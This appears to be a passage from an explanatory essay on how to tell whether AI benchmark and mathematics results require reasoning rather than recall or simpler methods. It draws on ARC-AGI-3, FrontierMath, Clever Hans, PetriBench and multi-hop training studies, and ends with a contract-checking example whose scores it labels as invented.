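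These scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 98.6% at the same effort with OpenAI's method of managing long conversations, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With that method, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

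Hidden reasoning may not be essential to this result. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's method, compared with 35.2% with notes alone. If "none" switches hidden reasoning off, most of the benefit must come from remembering the game. It is unclear what the setting did, because OpenAI's guide says that Astra does not accept it. Either way, the model played over many requests and could write notes, so it was not answering in a single pass.

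Programs can do part of the work here too. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho reached 100% on the public games in July 2026. In Tycho, a language model writes a program that simulates the game, tests it against what happens, and uses it to plan. The official scores are based on a different set of games, so they are not directly comparable with Tycho's result.

### Problems nobody had solved

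An unsolved problem rules out recall of a finished answer more firmly than any altered or newly written problem. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

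FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of mostly private problems with known answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, this result is weaker evidence against recall than a proof of an open conjecture.

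These successes could all have come from recombining known methods. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from existing techniques, so familiar parts aren't evidence that a proof was produced without reasoning. But the parts still have to be selected and combined. If a proof took 20 steps and each could use any of 1,000 known techniques, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Anyone who explains the proofs as retrieval, as Kambhampati does, therefore also has to explain how the model finds a sequence that works.

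One possible explanation is search with a checker such as Lean, which could pick out a rare valid proof from thousands of failed attempts. The published proof would look the same as one the model had found at the first attempt. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied a search system, AlphaEvolve, to 67 problems, where it rediscovered or improved known solutions. AlphaEvolve repeatedly changes programs and keeps those that score well.

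The available information about tool use differs between the three results. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved the unit distance problem in one shot. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean or anything else outside the chain of thought had helped, he answered that people don't use Lean when they reason. That suggests the model worked without a proof checker, but outsiders cannot confirm this because they have only a rewritten summary of its chain of thought.

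Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has usually let models run Python code during the test. Scores may therefore depend partly on this tool, which models can use to check small cases or carry out long calculations.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the models found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and that the Lean version followed the next day. Lean therefore seems to have confirmed a finished proof rather than guided the search for it. The dates don't show how many earlier attempts there were, or whether other models checked and rejected any of them.

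## How to show that a result needs reasoning

The claim that only reasoning achieves a result means that a reasoning model achieves it and that no other method can. A good experiment can establish the first part. The second is much harder to support, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. For example, a model that proves an open conjecture can't have remembered the proof, but some other method might also have found it. Testing many substitutes that fail can't prove that only reasoning works, because another substitute might still succeed.

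Only a theorem can rule out methods that nobody has tried, and it applies only to methods that fit its definitions. The ceilings that He and colleagues define apply to every computation of fixed depth, but not to a ten-line program that tracks the cups.

The claim that a result needs reasoning can also be true merely by definition. If reasoning includes every procedure whose steps depend on earlier ones, then an algebra program reasons too and can't count as a substitute for reasoning. Experimenters therefore have to define what counts as a substitute before they know which ones succeed.

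Experiments can support the weaker claim that the best substitutes so far fall short on certain inputs. This evidence is stronger the harder people have tried to make substitutes work. For example, GPT-2 Small could barely multiply five-digit numbers without a chain of thought until researchers tried gradually removing the chain during training.

### What a test score says about ability

In the early 1900s a horse in Germany called Clever Hans seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans* (1907). When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of tests if the questioner knew it, and in 8% if nobody present did. To test addition, the horse's owner whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans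 got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each test knowing the sum, he got 29 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that fatigue could not explain the difference.

Hans was watching the questioner, whose head jerked up slightly when the taps reached the right number. When large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner, he was right in 2 of 35 tests. When he wore the blinders but the questioner stood in view, he was right in 89% of tests, so the blinders themselves did not cause the wrong answers. Experiments that switch off a model's thinking often lack a control like this.

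Tests with smaller blinders gave a misleading result. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of these. His owner counted these as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it seem that he could answer correctly about half the time without seeing anyone.

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance, which is how it does on a test, from its competence, which is what it is able to do. The horse Clever Hans performed well on arithmetic tests without being able to add. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines tend to neglect the opposite case, in which a system has an ability but fails the test. For example, babies seem to expect objects to fall, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats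 in the air. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, and not because they don't know that things fall.

In one of Firestone's examples about machines, image-recognition networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", which suggested that they could not recognise things by shape. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which surface texture gave no clue to the object, and these networks labelled such pictures by shape. The earlier networks had not learned to do this because their training did not require it.

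Adjusting a test for a subject's other limitations can also confirm that it lacks the ability being tested. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but no grammar. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People learn one of these problems from six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance on it after a million. Firestone finds that the failure isn't explained by poor visual acuity, a limited choice of answers or a task designed for people. This is strong evidence that those nine designs lack the ability, but it doesn't rule out that a different design could have it.

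Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They compare a model that must answer directly to a student who can solve a problem with pen and paper but not mentally. In their view, the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. That is right if the question is what the model can do under good conditions, but the failure is relevant evidence if the question is whether the model can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. In that case, a test only needs to rule out unrelated causes of failure, such as the way models receive text. As *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens, without direct access to the letters.

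### Fixing the standard and trying the substitutes

The first step is to specify the inputs and what counts as success, including whether the intermediate steps must be correct as well as the answer. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that 14.5% of correct outputs came after incorrect intermediate steps. Those outputs count as successes only if the standard covers the answer alone.

The questions also shouldn't contain cues that let a model find the answer without reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses logic problems with new random names each time. To make a statement unprovable, the software corrupts one randomly chosen premise, so its position can't reveal the answer.

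The next step is to try four substitutes on the same questions:

| Substitute | If it does as well as the reasoning model | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The same model answering directly | The model doesn't need its chain on these questions | The model benefits from its chain, but different training might remove the need |
| A predictor trained for the task | A single pass is enough for inputs like these, if that is all the predictor uses | It may lack data, layers or a good training method |
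| Many samples at equal cost | One long chain isn't necessary, given the same way of choosing an answer | A better checker might find right answers that a vote misses |
| A conventional program | The calculation doesn't need a language model, though reading the question might | Someone may still write a better program |

Each substitute should get a fair chance. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at judging sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

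Grading direct answers takes particular care because a model may know the answer but reply in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise, as Kimi-K2.5 probably did. When the possible answers are fixed, experimenters can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each one instead of grading its reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which these probabilities revealed a model's ability that was not apparent from its replies.

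### Adding steps without adding other difficulties

Direct answers might fall short because the problem has many dependent steps, or because the question is long, uses unfamiliar words or includes distracting details. The third step is therefore to increase the number of dependent steps while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for showing that a result needs reasoning. Its questions concern Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold counters and transitions that move them. A transition might remove one counter from each of two places and add one to a third. One question asks for the smallest number of moves that will put a given number of counters in a given place. The software that generates the questions has separate settings for how much structure determines the answer and how much only distracts.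 Koussios and colleagues varied both settings and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions at each combination. Its accuracy mostly fell smoothly as the nets became more complex.

If a substitute gets worse when the relevant structure grows but not when the distractions do, simple distraction can't explain the decline. If the reasoning model holds up as the relevant structure grows, dependent steps become a more plausible explanation. Other explanations remain possible because the setting for relevant structure can add width as well as depth. Koussios and colleagues could not separate the settings for relevant structure and distractions at all in a task that asks how many arrangements of counters are possible within a few moves, because any working addition to the net changes the answer.

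The comparison also has to keep the input format fixed. On the hard questions, four models averaged 29.9% when the net was given as a compact list of connections and 36.5% when it was given in a longer standard format. Reasoning effort made a much larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% on hard questions at medium effort, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 77.8% at the highest effort. This is evidence that a longer chain of reasoning helps this model, but the benchmark can't show that only a reasoning model can answer the questions, because a conventional solver checked the answers.

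A good score at several problem sizes also doesn't show that a model has a general method. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a model on a whole family of problems, whose sizes can increase as models improve. Even strong models did reasonably well only over a limited range of ordering problems and failed the test for the family as a whole. The substitute and the reasoning model should both be given the same test.

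### New combinations and the amount of training data

The fourth step is to test the substitute on new combinations of parts that were in its training data. If it succeeds, it hasn't merely stored the combinations. If it fails, the task may need more steps than the substitute can perform, but the substitute may also have trained on too few combinations to learn how the parts fit together.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) show in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* how easy it is to confuse the two. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in a single forward pass. The training text contained some of the possible questions and every individual fact about 500 people, who were linked by 20 relations such as "teacher". The table gives the percentage of new questions that the models got right.

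| Training questions of the same length | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | – | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100 |

The same architecture got every question right when it was trained on two million questions. Anyone who had stopped at a million would probably have concluded that four steps were too many for one pass.

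Yao and colleagues then kept four steps but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. This reduced the possible sequences of relations from 160,000 to 400, and 20,000 training questions were enough. So most of the need for data came from the number of combinations, not the number of steps. Training on two-step questions first, then adding longer ones, also cut the required number of four-step questions to 100,000.

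The trained network looked up the people one after another in successive layers, so much longer questions should require more layers. Yao and colleagues prove a limit of this kind under an assumption about attention, but for a network of this size, their limit requires a second layer only when a question has more than a million steps.

### Changing an intermediate result

Altering the chain comes last because it shows how one model reaches its answers and provides little evidence about other methods. The most informative alterations are those for which the experimenter can predict a specific new answer. In the orange problem, the six apples cost 18 dollars. If the experimenter changes 18 to 20 wherever this cost appears in the chain and removes everything derived from it, 10 dollars remain for two oranges, and the answer should change from 6 to 5.

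If the model answers 5, it has used the written number. If it gives some other wrong answer, the edit may only have disrupted its calculation. If it still answers 6, it may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the error, so the experimenter should also make the edit and require an immediate answer. But even a model that always uses its chain might learn to do the task without one, as GPT-2 Small did with multiplication.

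### A contract example

Suppose a company wants to use software to answer questions about whether its customers have complied with their contracts. The correct answer is yes for half the questions and no for the rest. The company tests four methods on combinations of clauses like those in the classifier's training data, then tests the two best methods on new combinations. The scores in this example are invented.

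| Method | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model with its chain | 82% | 78% |
| Trained classifier | 79% | 55% |
| Majority vote of sixteen cheap direct answers | 66% | not tested |
| One direct answer | 61% | not tested |

Sixteen direct answers use about as much compute as one answer with a chain of thought. If each direct answer were independently right 61% of the time on every question, a majority vote would be right about 81% of the time. The actual vote is right only 66% of the time, so the model must be repeating many of its mistakes, and more votes are unlikely to help much.

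The classifier can replace the reasoning model if the company needs 75% on familiar combinations, but only the reasoning model passes if it needs 80%. With 300 test questions, though, the 3-point gap between 82% and 79% could easily be due to chance. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the test would need about 1,400 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors.

If the company needs 75% on new combinations, the classifier's 55% is far too low and barely better than guessing. Most companies will have a mixture of familiar and new combinations. The classifier's overall accuracy falls below 75% once more than one question in six involves a new combination, while the reasoning model's never falls below 78%. The same scores can therefore justify either choice, depending on how many new combinations appear in next year's contracts. The company also still hasn't tried a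 conventional program, which might handle the dates and sums once a person or a language model has extracted them.

None of this explains why the classifier fails on new combinations. To find out, the company could write two sets of test questions with the same number of clauses, similar wording and equally unfamiliar combinations. In one set, each clause can be checked separately. The customer must have insurance, give notice, name the right contact and pay at least $9,500. In the other set, each clause depends on the one before it. The delivery date is the date of inspection, payment is due 30 days after delivery, and late payment cancels a $500 discount on a price of $10,000. If inspection was on 3 March, payment was due on 2 April, so a customer who paid $9,500 on 5 April lost the discount and still owes $500.

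The company should then train the classifier on more combinations of both kinds, excluding the test combinations, and separately try a version with more layers. If more data raises its score on both sets to about 78%, the problem was a lack of training data. A shortage of sequential steps is the better explanation if the classifier learns the separate clauses but stays near 55% on the dependent ones, and extra layers let it handle longer sequences with the same data. A flat score alone would be weaker evidence, because the scores of Yao and colleagues' four-step models were also nearly flat up to a million questions.

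The company may be unable to collect enough contracts to finish this test. If the classifier needs two million labelled examples and the company has only five thousand, the reasoning model may be the only one of the four methods the company can use on new combinations, even though a single pass would be enough in principle.
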